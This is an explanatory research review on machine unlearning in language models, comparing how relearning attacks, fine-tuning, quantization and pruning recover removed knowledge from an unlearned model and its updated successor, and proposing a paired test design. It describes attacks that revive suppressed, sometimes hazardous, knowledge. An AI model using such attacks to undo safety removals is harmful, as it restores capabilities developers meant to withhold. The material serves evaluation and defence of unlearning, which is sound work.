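# Comparing relearning attacks on an unlearned model and its updated successor

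## Unlearning, relearning attacks and model updates

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained machine learning model without retraining it from scratch. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that knowledge might be a person's private details, the text of a copyrighted novel or technical material that the developer considers dangerous. The developer runs an unlearning procedure, checks that the model no longer answers questions on the subject, and releases it. Later, the developer trains the model further, or compresses it to run on cheaper hardware, and releases the result as a new version. It is then unclear whether the removal still holds, and asking the new version the same questions is a weak test. A stronger test is to attack both versions by training a copy of each on the same data, and to compare how fast and how far the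 knowledge comes back.

Unlearning starts from two sets of text, a forget set with examples of what the model should lose and a retain set with examples of what it should keep. Ideally, the result would match a model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Retraining is too expensive to repeat for every removal, so most methods for language models adjust the existing weights (the billions of numbers set during training) to approximate the retrained model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this aim from the more modest one of output suppression, which means lowering the probability of unwanted answers while disturbing other answers as little as possible. Often only output suppression is feasible, because developers don't know which training documents gave the model a particular ability.

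A broad class of methods, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, describe it, minimises one sum:

L(θ) = L_sup(θ; forget set) + λ · L_ret(θ; retain set)

Here θ is the model's weights. L_sup falls as the unwanted answers become less likely, L_ret falls as behaviour on the retain set stays closer to normal, and λ sets the trade-off. A simple choice for L_sup gives gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by moving the weights in the direction that makes the forget set less probable. The sum depends only on the model's current behaviour and has no term for what a little more training would bring back.

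### Hidden and removed knowledge

That omission is why researchers distinguish removed knowledge from hidden knowledge. Knowledge is removed if it is gone from the weights, and hidden if it remains in some form but ordinary questions no longer draw it out. The model scores zero on a quiz in both cases, but it can regain removed knowledge only by learning it again.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, scored 78.90 before gradient-ascent unlearning and 0.00 after it. Rewritten prompts, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and compression did not restore the lost answers, but further training brought the score back to 78.21. Some of that recovery may be fresh learning, depending on what the training data contained, so the score alone does not prove that the old knowledge had survived.

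For comparison, *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) includes a model that was never trained on the forget set. The paper measures extraction strength, which is high when a model can regenerate the rest of an answer from a short opening. When the comparison model was fine-tuned on a random tenth of the forget set, its extraction strength stayed low throughout, which is roughly how a model should respond to this attack if unlearning has truly removed the data.

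A short calculation shows how two models can agree on every answer and still part company after one training step. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, treat a model as a stack of layers that turns an input x into a list of features φ(x), followed by a last layer that turns the features into predictions. Take one training step of size η on an example a, and change only the last layer. The prediction for any input b then shifts by

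−η · (φ(a) · φ(b)) · g

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction for a. If an unlearned model and a retrained model make the same predictions, g is the same for both. The product φ(a) · φ(b), however, measures how alike the two inputs are inside the network, and here the models may differ. If they do, the same training step moves their predictions apart.

The algebra applies to any network with a linear last layer, including most language models, but the experiments covered only image classifiers. Dolgova and colleagues found in these experiments that, across eight unlearning methods, feature mismatch tracked how far an unlearned model departed from the retrained one after partial relearning.

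### The relearning attack

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it, for example, to turn a general model into a legal assistant. In a relearning attack, someone fine-tunes a copy of an unlearned model to bring back the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove.

The attacker can do this with limited computing resources by using low-rank adapters (LoRA). The trainer freezes a weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 trainable numbers, about 0.8 percent of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. The trainer can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it into W afterwards. Developers also use adapters for unlearning, though this seems to make the unlearning easier to reverse.

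The relevant form of the attack comes from *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Earlier studies had generally fine-tuned directly on the forgotten material, so the attack data might simply contain the answers. Hu and colleagues excluded the answers from their attack data. Their attacker has a small amount of related text but neither the original model nor the full forget set. The attacker can fine-tune the unlearned model because its weights are public or because the provider sells fine-tuning as a service. Hu and colleagues named the method benign relearning because the text can be innocent.

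One of their tests used TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. Before unlearning, the model could name "Le Petit Sultan" as a book by one of them, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. After gradient ascent, it answered "Tensor Law" instead. Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned it on question-and-answer pairs that mentioned only another of his books, "Promise by the Seine", and it named "Le Petit Sultan" again. The model cannot have learned that title from the attack data, which never included it. The attack recovered the missing keywords more than 70 percent of the time when unlearning had been shallow, but deeper unlearning made recovery harder. On TOFU, the success rate dropped once the attack ran past 40 steps.

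A more artificial experiment in the same paper gives some idea where the recovered knowledge comes from. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b to memorise lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred. They unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, then fine-tuned it on fragments that stopped at "Anthony", so the attack data never contained the pair. How often the pair returned depended on how many times it had occurred in the original lists. With seven occurrences, the model produced it in 8 percent of trials after 7 attack steps, 48 percent after 12 and every trial after 17. With five, the rate was 17 percent after 12 steps and 97 percent by the last step. With three, it reached only 23 percent by the last step, and a pair that had occurred once never returned.

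The attack was most effective at reviving associations that the original training had made strong. Its success also depended on the fine-tuning text. Women's names brought the pair back in 20 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for gibberish.

Papers from 2026 still report the weakness. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) confirms that harmless data can restore forgotten answers, but disputes the emphasis on shared topics. In its tests, training on questions with the same sentence pattern about different authors recovered more than training on other facts about the same author. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) similarly found that most of a removed behaviour could return after ten fine-tuning steps.

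### What counts as an update

An update here is any change to the weights after the developer tested the removal, most obviously further fine-tuning, but also merging and pruning. Merging combines the weights of several models, or folds one or more adapters into a model. Pruning deletes weights, or whole units of the network, that seem to contribute little.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model takes less memory. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so each weight is rounded to the nearest available value. If those values are 0.1 apart, a weight that unlearning shifted from 0.31 to 0.28 rounds to 0.3 both before and after the shift, so quantization erases the change. *QUAIL* (2026) identifies this as the reason quantization can restore removed knowledge without any training data, though *KUDA* (2026) describes an unlearning method that largely survives quantization.

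A test of the old version does not automatically cover the new one, because the update replaced the weights that were tested. Fine-tuning raises a more specific worry because it is mechanically the same operation as a relearning attack. A developer who fine-tunes an unlearned model on innocent text near the removed subject may unintentionally be running a weak relearning attack. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that benign retraining recovered target knowledge in most of the unlearned models it examined. McKinney and colleagues propose that developers who want to keep training a model without losing the unlearning effect reapply the old unlearning update after each round.

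The released weights can differ from the tested weights from the first day. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) notes that developers typically compress language models for deployment, so a full-precision test may cover a model that no user ever uses. Mathematical guarantees have the same problem. According to *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026), a deployed service works with rounded numbers that drift away from the exact system in the proof, so the developer has to certify the concrete model at release.

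An update could also make a relearning attack harder, either by suppressing the removed knowledge more strongly or by damaging the model so that it learns everything more slowly.

### The paired comparison

Version A is the unlearned model that passed its test, and version B is its successor. The paired comparison measures whether the same attack recovers more of the removed knowledge from B than from A, or recovers it sooner.

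Attacking B alone would leave this open. Many unlearned models yield to relearning, so a recovery from B might be no worse than the recovery that A would have shown on the day of its approval. A supplies the baseline. (If the attack restores everything in A within ten steps, B can match A exactly and both are poor. The comparison measures the effect of the update, and a developer who wants to know whether B is safe enough needs an absolute standard as well.)

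Take an invented example. Before any attack, A and B each answer 2 out of 100 questions about a fictitious author correctly, and a repeat of the original test finds no difference between them. After 20 steps of the same attack, A answers 10 correctly and B answers 45. The update has evidently changed something that the quiz could not detect, although the two numbers alone cannot establish what. The full design runs as follows:

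1. Fix the attack set (the examples used for fine-tuning), the evaluation set (held-out questions about the removed knowledge) and the training recipe before attacking either version.
2. Attack a copy of A and a copy of B with the same recipe and the same seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. Repeat with other seeds.
3. Score both copies at regular intervals. Accuracy plotted against attack steps gives a relearning curve for each version.
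4. Compare how many steps each version takes to reach a threshold chosen in advance, and how much knowledge has returned by the end.
5. Run the attack on control models, to check whether B regained removed knowledge more easily or simply learns everything faster.
6. Decide whether B is worse than A by more than a margin fixed before the test.

No published study appears to run this whole design on a real successor of a deployed model. A developer may have done it privately.

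The closest published experiment comes from Li and colleagues, who worked with Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model. Their method aims to stop a model from acquiring chosen facts, which differs from removing facts that the model already holds. They attacked the protected model for ten epochs, or passes through the attack data. Separately, they fine-tuned the protected model on economics for two epochs and then ran the same ten-epoch attack on the result. They also put an unprotected model through both sequences. Extraction strength at the end of each attack came out like this:

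| Model | Attacked directly | Attacked after economics fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protected | 5.377% | 5.063% |
| Unprotected | 6.868% | 6.502% |

After the economics training, extraction strength fell by about as much in the unprotected model (0.37 percentage points) as in the protected one (0.31), so there is little reason to think the training strengthened the protection. It may have made later learning of this kind slightly harder in general. The drops could also be noise, since each figure comes from a single run.

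Other studies share parts of the design. Tang and Khanna attacked one removal both as a separate adapter and after merging it into the weights. However, the removal targeted a behaviour, and they attacked the merged model through a fresh adapter, so the two attack procedures differed. *ICU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, retests its first removal at different stages of a sequence of 100 unlearning tasks. With some methods, the supposedly forgotten answers partly came back during the sequence. Those retests used only questions, with no relearning attack on the earlier or later versions.

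## How an update can change what an attack recovers

An update can change what an attack recovers in at least four ways, and each predicts a different relearning curve for the successor. Take a single question about the removed knowledge. A language model gives every possible answer a score, and d is the amount by which the highest-scoring wrong answer beats the right one. The model answers correctly once d falls below zero. If each attack step lowers d by an amount r, then

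steps to recovery ≈ d / r

Real training is less regular than this, but the fraction is enough to distinguish the four effects. Suppose unlearning left version A with d = 5 and each attack step reduces d by 0.5. The right answer then returns after ten steps.

- The update may restore access to hidden knowledge. It pushes d below zero by itself, version B answers correctly before anyone attacks it, and its curve starts higher than A's.
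- The update may bring B nearer to recovery without showing it. If d drops from 5 to 1, B still gives the wrong answer and a quiz finds nothing, but the attack now needs two steps instead of ten. The curve has the same start and a steeper rise.
- The update may overwrite the knowledge. When the attack set leaves out the answer, the attack can lower d only through whatever still connects the attack examples to the removed fact inside the network. If the update has replaced those connections, r falls towards zero for that question. Many answers never come back, and the curve levels off lower.
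- The update may change how readily B learns anything at all. Then r rises or falls for every subject, and all learning curves shift together. Long training can reduce a network's plasticity (its ability to learn new things), which would make B look safer than it is.

The invented scores below, each out of 100 questions, show what these effects might look like. The last column comes from a separate fine-tuning run that teaches each version new facts unrelated to the removed knowledge.

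| Version | Before attack | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | New facts after 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| B, access restored | 35 | 45 | 65 | 20 |
| B, nearer to recovery | 2 | 45 | 62 | 20 |
| B, knowledge overwritten | 2 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| B, learns everything faster | 2 | 45 | 75 | 50 |

After ten steps, a B that is nearer to recovery and a B that learns everything faster both score 45, but they differ on the new facts. A real update could also do several of these things at once, such as reviving some answers and overwriting others.

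Most published experiments on updates would provide data for only the "before attack" column for B. The researchers update an unlearned model, ask it questions and report the score, which measures the knowledge visible after the update but not whether B resists a further attack as well as A did. Of the studies discussed below, only *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) and *TRACE* (2026) include an attack on both versions, and neither uses a relearning attack to test an ordinary fine-tuning update of a language model.

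### Fine-tuning that brings knowledge back into view

The cleanest evidence that innocent training can restore access comes from image classifiers, where retraining from scratch takes little enough compute to serve as a control. Siddiqui and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. They then tried to make it forget 500 atypical pictures out of the 5,000 of aeroplanes. A classifier will recognise an ordinary aeroplane picture even if it has never seen it, so testing on ordinary pictures couldn't have shown whether any trace of them remained. A classifier retrained without the atypical pictures scored a little under 50 percent on them.

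Several unlearning methods brought accuracy on the forgotten pictures down to about that level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned classifiers for ten epochs on the retained pictures alone. With the most vulnerable methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures jumped to nearly 100 percent. These methods included SCRUB, which pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from their original values while holding its other outputs steady. The same fine-tuning did not raise the retrained classifier's accuracy on the forgotten pictures, so learning about aeroplanes in general can't explain the jump. The pattern also held for a larger classifier and for other image collections.

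Recovery was a bit weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on test pictures it had never seen instead of the retained pictures. Developers often mix old training data into an update so that the model doesn't lose earlier skills. If language models behave like these classifiers, mixing in old data may revive more removed knowledge than new data alone would.

It is a real "if". Removing 500 known pictures is a much better defined task than removing a subject that a language model picked up from countless documents. But the same thing does seem to happen in language models. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 400 question-and-answer pairs about TOFU's invented authors. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the model for 50 steps on 200 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions with answers. Accuracy on the forgotten questions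 changed as follows:

| Unlearning method | Before fine-tuning | After 50 steps | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 0.028 | 0.436 | +0.408 |
| SCRUB | 0.037 | 0.113 | +0.076 |
| SalUn | 0.011 | 0.222 | +0.211 |
| DurableUn-SAF | 0.040 | 0.000 | −0.040 |

In the same study, models on which unlearning had clearly failed scored around 0.6, so gradient ascent lost most of its effect in 50 steps. SalUn, which concentrates unlearning on the weights that matter most for the forget set, started with a lower score than SCRUB but regained nearly three times as much. The starting scores therefore did not predict which of the two would hold up better. The instructions were unrelated to the invented authors, but a shared question-and-answer format may have contributed to the recovery, given what Yoon and colleagues found about sentence patterns.

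The zero for DurableUn-SAF, the paper's own method, is suspect. Before fine-tuning, that model answered only 4.5 percent of the questions it was supposed to still be able to answer, compared with 52.1 percent for the gradient-ascent model. Khan and Sohel attribute the zero to the shape of the loss their method produces, but general damage to the model seems at least as likely. A damaged model could produce a flat relearning curve even if nothing had been selectively removed. The table also shows no spread across seeds, so the gap between SCRUB and SalUn may be smaller than it looks.

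With longer fine-tuning, unlearned knowledge returns gradually enough to track. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two unlearning methods on Zephyr-7b-beta, using WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of bad answers, while representation misdirection (RMU) scrambles the model's internal response to dangerous text. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model on school mathematics problems or on sorting news stories, until it did the new task as well as a model that had never been unlearned.

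Neither task is related to biological weapons, yet both models answered more of the WMDP biology questions correctly as fine-tuning continued. RMU looked better before fine-tuning, but it lost its effect faster. A developer who tests an update after one epoch and ships it after five could easily miss this loss.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make unlearning hold up better, with a method they call invariant LLM unlearning (ILU). It adds a penalty to the ordinary unlearning loss:

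L_unlearn(θ) + λ · (∂L_task(w · f_θ) / ∂w)², evaluated at w = 1

Here f_θ is the model's output, L_task is the loss on some fine-tuning task and w is a dummy multiplier. The penalty is small when the task loss is flat with respect to w, so later training on the task pushes the model less in that direction. It constrains only one direction out of billions, so the model can still change in others. Even so, Wang and colleagues report a 23 percent average gain in robustness over RMU across six fine-tuning tasks, even when the penalty used a single task during unlearning. The effect of an update evidently depends on both the update data and how the developer did the original unlearning.

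All of these language-model results concern visible knowledge. They show that the start of B's curve can move, sometimes a long way. They don't show what an attack recovers after an update that leaves the start unchanged, which is when a developer most needs the paired comparison.

### Distance from the original model

Why would training on retained data revive something that the data never mention? Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable methods had barely moved the model. They measured the straight-line distance between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θ_A:

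‖θ_A − θ₀‖ = √(sum over all weights of (change in that weight)²)

Methods that moved the weights further generally resisted relearning better. SCRUB had moved them only slightly and recovered almost completely.

Their other measurement is accuracy along the straight path between the two models, where the weights are (1 − t)θ₀ + tθ_A for t between 0 and 1. The models are linearly connected if accuracy stays high all the way, and separated by a barrier if it collapses in the middle. There was no barrier between the original classifier and the one unlearned with SCRUB, but there was one between the original and the retrained classifier.

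Distance from the original weights predicted resistance to relearning better than the barrier did. Connectivity-based fine-tuning, one of the paper's new methods, deliberately raised a barrier but left the weights fairly close to the original, and it resisted relearning less well than methods that increased the distance directly. The simplest of those methods added random noise to every weight and then repaired the model by fine-tuning it on retained data. The most resistant classifiers also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

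It is tempting to carry this over to updates and to call B safe if it has moved further from the original than A. A small calculation shows the problem. Let u be the change that unlearning made to the weights. Suppose the update reverses half of u and adds an unrelated change w, of the same length as u and at right angles to it. B then differs from the original by 0.5u + w, and its distance is

√(0.5² + 1²) · ‖u‖ ≈ 1.12 ‖u‖

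B is 12 percent further from the original than A, even though the update undid half of the unlearning. Siddiqui and colleagues compared unlearning methods with one another, so their results don't establish that distance predicts the effect of an ordinary update.

They did, however, run one experiment with the structure the question calls for. They took classifiers that had already been through unlearning, gave them further training meant to harden them, and compared how well they resisted relearning attacks before and after that training. Training that pushed the weights away from the original substantially improved resistance for classifiers unlearned with SCRUB, as did training that raised a barrier. Tampering attack resistance (TAR), a method designed for this purpose in language models, did not improve resistance.

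A successor can therefore be harder to attack than its predecessor, at least in image classifiers. But the extra phase was designed to increase resistance, so this result doesn't show whether an ordinary update could have the same effect.

Another result in the paper gives some reason to think it might. One baseline method fine-tuned the original classifier on retained pictures for 100 epochs with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The resulting model resisted relearning better than one unlearned with SCRUB. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, such fine-tuning failed to remove the pictures meant to be forgotten. The relearning attacks also fine-tuned on retained pictures, for ten epochs and without weight decay, and they revived the forgotten ones. The runs differ in length and starting model, so weight decay isn't the only possible explanation. But whether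 further training overwrites knowledge or revives it may depend on settings that a developer chooses for other reasons.

### Reapplying the unlearning update

A developer who finds removed knowledge back in view after an update could unlearn it again from the beginning. McKinney and colleagues tested their cheaper proposal, which adds the stored difference between the unlearned and original weights to the updated model:

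θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + (θ_unlearned − θ_original)

The researchers used Zephyr-7b-beta again. The model answered 64.3 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly before unlearning and about 30 percent afterwards, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model for 200 steps with eight sequences per step. Some runs used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, while others used harmless biology papers or a small part of the forget set.

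The relearning attacks restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. For models unlearned with RMU or ELM, another earlier method, even training on the Wikipedia articles restored the original score. K-FADE, which McKinney and colleagues developed, resisted training on Wikipedia best but did not withstand training on related papers.

Adding the stored difference lowered accuracy again, even in models that had trained directly on part of the forget set. K-FADE's stored difference worked better than those of the other methods, though it restored only some of the unlearning. Adding the difference only helps a developer who keeps control of the weights, for instance by offering fine-tuning as a service, because anyone who has downloaded the fine-tuned model can leave the difference out.

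McKinney and colleagues did not attack the models again after repairing them, so the experiment measured only visible knowledge. The repair made d in the fraction d / r positive again for many questions, but by an unknown amount. If it raised d to 5, the repaired model is back where the unlearned model started. If it raised d to only 0.5, the model would still pass the same quiz, but one attack step would undo the repair. A developer who relies on this method would need to treat the repaired model as a new version B and attack it alongside A.

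### Quantization and pruning

Compression changes a model without teaching it anything, so any knowledge that reappears must have been there already. Rounding cancels more of the small changes that unlearning made when the gap between neighbouring values is wide. With N bits, according to Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, that gap is

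s = max|W| / 2^(N−1)

where max|W| is the largest weight in the group.

Suppose the largest weight is 0.5 and unlearning shifted a typical weight by 0.001. At 8 bits, the gap between adjacent rounded values is about 0.004, so roughly one weight in four rounds to a different value. At 4 bits, the gap is 0.0625, and only about one in sixty does. Those few weights move by a whole gap, so the compressed model keeps a coarse, noisy remnant of the unlearning instead of returning exactly to the original.

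One remedy is to make larger changes in fewer places. Abitante and colleagues did the unlearning through adapters, which allow a learning rate of around 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ for ordinary unlearning. They merged the adapters into the weights before rounding. They tested this on Llama-2-7B, with the Harry Potter novels as the forget set, and used a score that is zero when an unlearned model leaks no more about its training data than a retrained model does. At 4 bits, with one version of gradient ascent, adapters moved the score from −25.68 to −5.86.

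This protects the start of B's curve but may not affect its slope. Fine-tuning seems to reverse adapter-based unlearning easily, so a method that withstands compression well could still do badly in a relearning attack.

How the developer compresses the model also matters, though Khan and Sohel's results are mixed. When they simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapter alone, accuracy on the forgotten questions rose from 0.028 to 0.262 for gradient ascent. When they merged the adapter into the model and compressed the result with a widely used library, the score fell from 0.070 to 0.014 at 4 bits and rose to 0.110 at 8 bits. The simulated results also varied with the random seed, with SalUn scoring between 0.051 and 0.147 after 4-bit rounding.

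Khan and Sohel conclude from their simulation that 8-bit rounding is harmless, but their evidence is poor. Every model in the simulation scored exactly zero at 8 bits, including one that had kept its knowledge and scored 0.636 before rounding. That looks more like a broken model or a scoring fault than a successful removal, and the 8-bit rise in the merged models is evidence against their conclusion.

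Rounding to lower precision did not restore any forgotten knowledge in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures stayed level until precision fell to about 8 bits, where the classifiers stopped working altogether. Fine-tuning the same classifiers had recovered almost everything they had forgotten. A model can evidently pass a compression test and fail a relearning attack, so neither test can replace the other.

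At least one published study, *TRACE*, attacked an unlearned language model both before and after compression. Its attack reconstructs removed text by comparing the original model with the unlearned one, without any relearning. On a full-precision unlearned Llama-2-7B, the attack scored 0.958 in ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the true text the reconstruction contains in the right order. On a 4-bit copy of the same model, it scored 0.951. It reproduced 95 percent of the texts exactly in both cases.

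On this evidence, 4-bit compression did nothing to stop the attack. But the comparison could hardly have shown compression helping the attack, because A was already at 0.958 and the compressed model had almost no room to do worse.

*TRACE* also tested pruning and tracked the perplexity of the removed text. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, so successful unlearning raises it.

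| Weights removed | Reconstruction score | Perplexity of removed text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.958 | 16.07 |
| 10% | 0.950 | 17.50 |
| 30% | 0.849 | 13.58 |
| 50% | 0.639 | 5.07 |

Heavy pruning lowered the reconstruction score, but perplexity suggests that it left the removed text less protected, since the text was far more predictable to the half-pruned model than to the unlearned one. The attack depends on the contrast between the original and unlearned models, so it weakened as pruning undid the unlearning that had created the contrast. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on up to 500 retained texts also lowered the score, but the paper attributes this to a harder search, so the drop doesn't show that the knowledge was gone.

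A relearning attack needs no access to the original model, and it would probably rank the pruned versions differently. The half-pruned model might well start with a higher score, because it already gives the removed text a higher probability. But it might also learn more slowly, because it has lost half its weights.

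## Choosing attack data that does not overlap the evaluation questions

If a relearning attack trains on the evaluation questions and their answers, almost any language model will soon answer them correctly, including one that never had the knowledge. A rise from 2 correct answers to 90 would then show that fine-tuning works, but not that the unlearned model had kept the knowledge.

Training on the tested facts could still reveal hidden knowledge through the speed of recovery, since a model should need fewer steps to regain a fact it still holds than to learn it for the first time. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that nobody knows how many steps count as fast. They add that some defences slow down fine-tuning, which lengthens the recovery without removing any information. Comparing B with A provides a baseline for recovery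 speed but doesn't correct for slower learning.

Hu, Fu and colleagues kept answers to the evaluation questions out of their attack data. This is easiest with a small attack set, because every added example could reveal an answer. Deeb and Roger's design (revised in February 2025) allows a much larger set.

### Splitting the removed facts

The design starts from a definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine a second world in which the true answer is 1949, and in which the developer trains and unlearns the model in the same way. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final weights give no clue to which world they came from. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning procedure. U removes the information completely if and only if

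I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here, I denotes mutual information, the amount by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If two years are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty about which is right. If an attacker can then name the right year from the weights 90 percent of the time, the weights contain at least 0.53 bits of information about it. The definition suits only questions that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as a choice between neighbouring years.

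Nobody can rerun history with the other answer, so Deeb and Roger estimate the quantity with an attack. The developer unlearns a collection of independent facts, meaning that someone who knew all but one of them still couldn't guess the last. A random split divides the collection into an attack set T and an evaluation set V. If unlearning merely suppressed such answers, training on T should lift the suppression, and V should come back as well. If unlearning removed the facts, T contains nothing from which to rebuild V. The developer then looks for the procedure U that minimises

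max over attacks of E[accuracy on V after Attack_T(U_{T∪V}(θ))]

where E averages over random splits.

Deeb and Roger tried this on Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, using four datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | How the split works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Four random fifths for T, one for V |
| MMLU | Exam-style questions, sorted into ten subject areas with little in common | Four areas for T, one for V, five as the retain set |
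| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, without near-duplicates | Four random fifths for T, one for V |
| Random Birthdays | Randomly generated names and birth years | Four random fifths for T, one for V |

Each part held 157 questions, so the attack used 628 and the evaluation used 157. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the evaluation used multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed just by making the model fail on one format. The model already knew the material in the first three datasets from pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text. Deeb and Roger had to teach it the birthdays by fine-tuning.

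They tested RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set) and training on random incorrect answers. On the three pretrained datasets, the attack restored accuracy on V to at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy after the same training.

That result depends on T and V being independent, which Deeb and Roger could test directly for only one dataset. They took a model that had never seen the birthdays, trained it on T, and scored it on V. Its best accuracy was 31.2 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and picking the best score from several settings may account for some of the excess. For the other datasets, no copy of Llama 3 without the knowledge exists, so the case for independence rests on how Deeb and Roger built the data. That case seems fairly safe for Years, because learning that Pac-Man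 appeared in 1980 doesn't help anyone to date the accession of Juan Carlos I.

Yoon and colleagues ran a similar check on TOFU and got a clearer result. They took a model that had never seen the removed authors and fine-tuned it on each of their attack sets. The model produced none of the target names at any checkpoint up to 47 steps.

A high score on V is strong evidence that the knowledge survived, but a low score shows only that this attack failed. The attack works only if training on T also undoes the suppression of V, which may depend on how finely the model separates the facts it suppresses. Deeb and Roger tested a difficult case by training birthdays into the first half of a model's layers and then unlearning some of them in the second half, with other people's birthdays as the retain set. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the birthdays to forget and stayed at 82 percent on the rest.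 The attack raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83 percent. Deeb and Roger expect the attack could still fail if a model hid each fact in a different part of the network.

The method also works only if the knowledge consists of separate facts. A developer who wants to remove a model's ability to write code can't easily divide that ability into two independent halves.

### A false recovery from duplicate names

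Deeb and Roger included the birthdays because random data ought to be independent by construction. In their first version, a few names mistakenly appeared more than once, with different birthdays. Training on T in that version recovered the unlearned birthdays, in line with the results on the other three datasets.

After an ICLR reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates with new, unique pairs and reran the experiments. Most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three unlearning methods, gradient difference and training on incorrect answers, whose recovery rates fell below 35 percent. The rate for RMU stayed high. They describe the correction in an appendix to the revised paper.

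It isn't clear how a few duplicates could have such a large effect, and the appendix gives no mechanism. A second entry with a different year teaches the model the wrong answer to the question in V, so this was not simple leakage. The contradictory entries may have changed how the model stored the birthdays, or how unlearning acted on them. The faulty result also agreed with the other three, which probably made it easier to overlook.

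The corrected result matters when choosing evaluation facts, because what a model learns in a short fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than what it learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes rather superficial changes, but they leave the question open because they have only one dataset of this kind. Models also learn about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning, so a paired comparison using only TOFU might recover little from either version while real pretraining knowledge remained hidden in both.

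### Degrees of overlap

Exact duplicates are the simplest form of overlap, and a random split can put one copy in T and the other in V. With four fifths of the questions in T and one fifth in V, this happens to a duplicated pair with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Fifty duplicated questions in a pool of 785 would therefore put about 16 leaked answers into an evaluation set of 157, enough to raise the score of a model that otherwise scored at chance by about 8 percentage points. Duplicates therefore have to be removed before the split.

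Paraphrases do the same damage but are harder to find. WMDP contains two questions about the same program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee that differ by little more than a space, and a search for identical text would probably miss even those. To build WMDP-Deduped, Deeb and Roger first used keywords to discard questions that followed a common template, such as asking what a piece of code outputs. They then turned each question and each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared pairs by cosine similarity:

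cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The similarity cut-off was 0.7 for cybersecurity and 0.6 for biology. Pairs just below the cut-off were also read to check that they did not concern the same fact. The filter kept 785 of the 3,260 questions. Most of the discarded questions were not really duplicates, so this caution made the evaluation set smaller and increased sampling error.

Two questions can also share a fact without looking alike. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions about five historical episodes, including the Salem witch trials and the Battle of Talas. One asks which battle ended the Tang dynasty's expansion into Central Asia, and the answer is the Battle of Talas. An attack using almost any other Talas question would show the model this answer, because the instructions for generating the questions required each one to make clear which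 episode it concerned. Assigning each episode entirely to either the attack data or the evaluation questions prevents this.

Singh and colleagues did this in one of their attacks on JensUn, their own unlearning method. JensUn trains a model to answer "No idea" to the unwanted questions, using a bounded measure of the distance between probability distributions so that long unlearning does less damage. The attack trained the model on all the questions about two episodes and tested it on the other 60. It recovered 3 answers after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. An answer counted as recovered if the model gave it in response to any of many rephrasings of the question.

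In a second test, they unlearned the 20 Salem questions and then trained on 2, 5 or 10 of them. After 1,000 steps, the model answered 0 of the remaining 18, 1 of 15 and 1 of 10.

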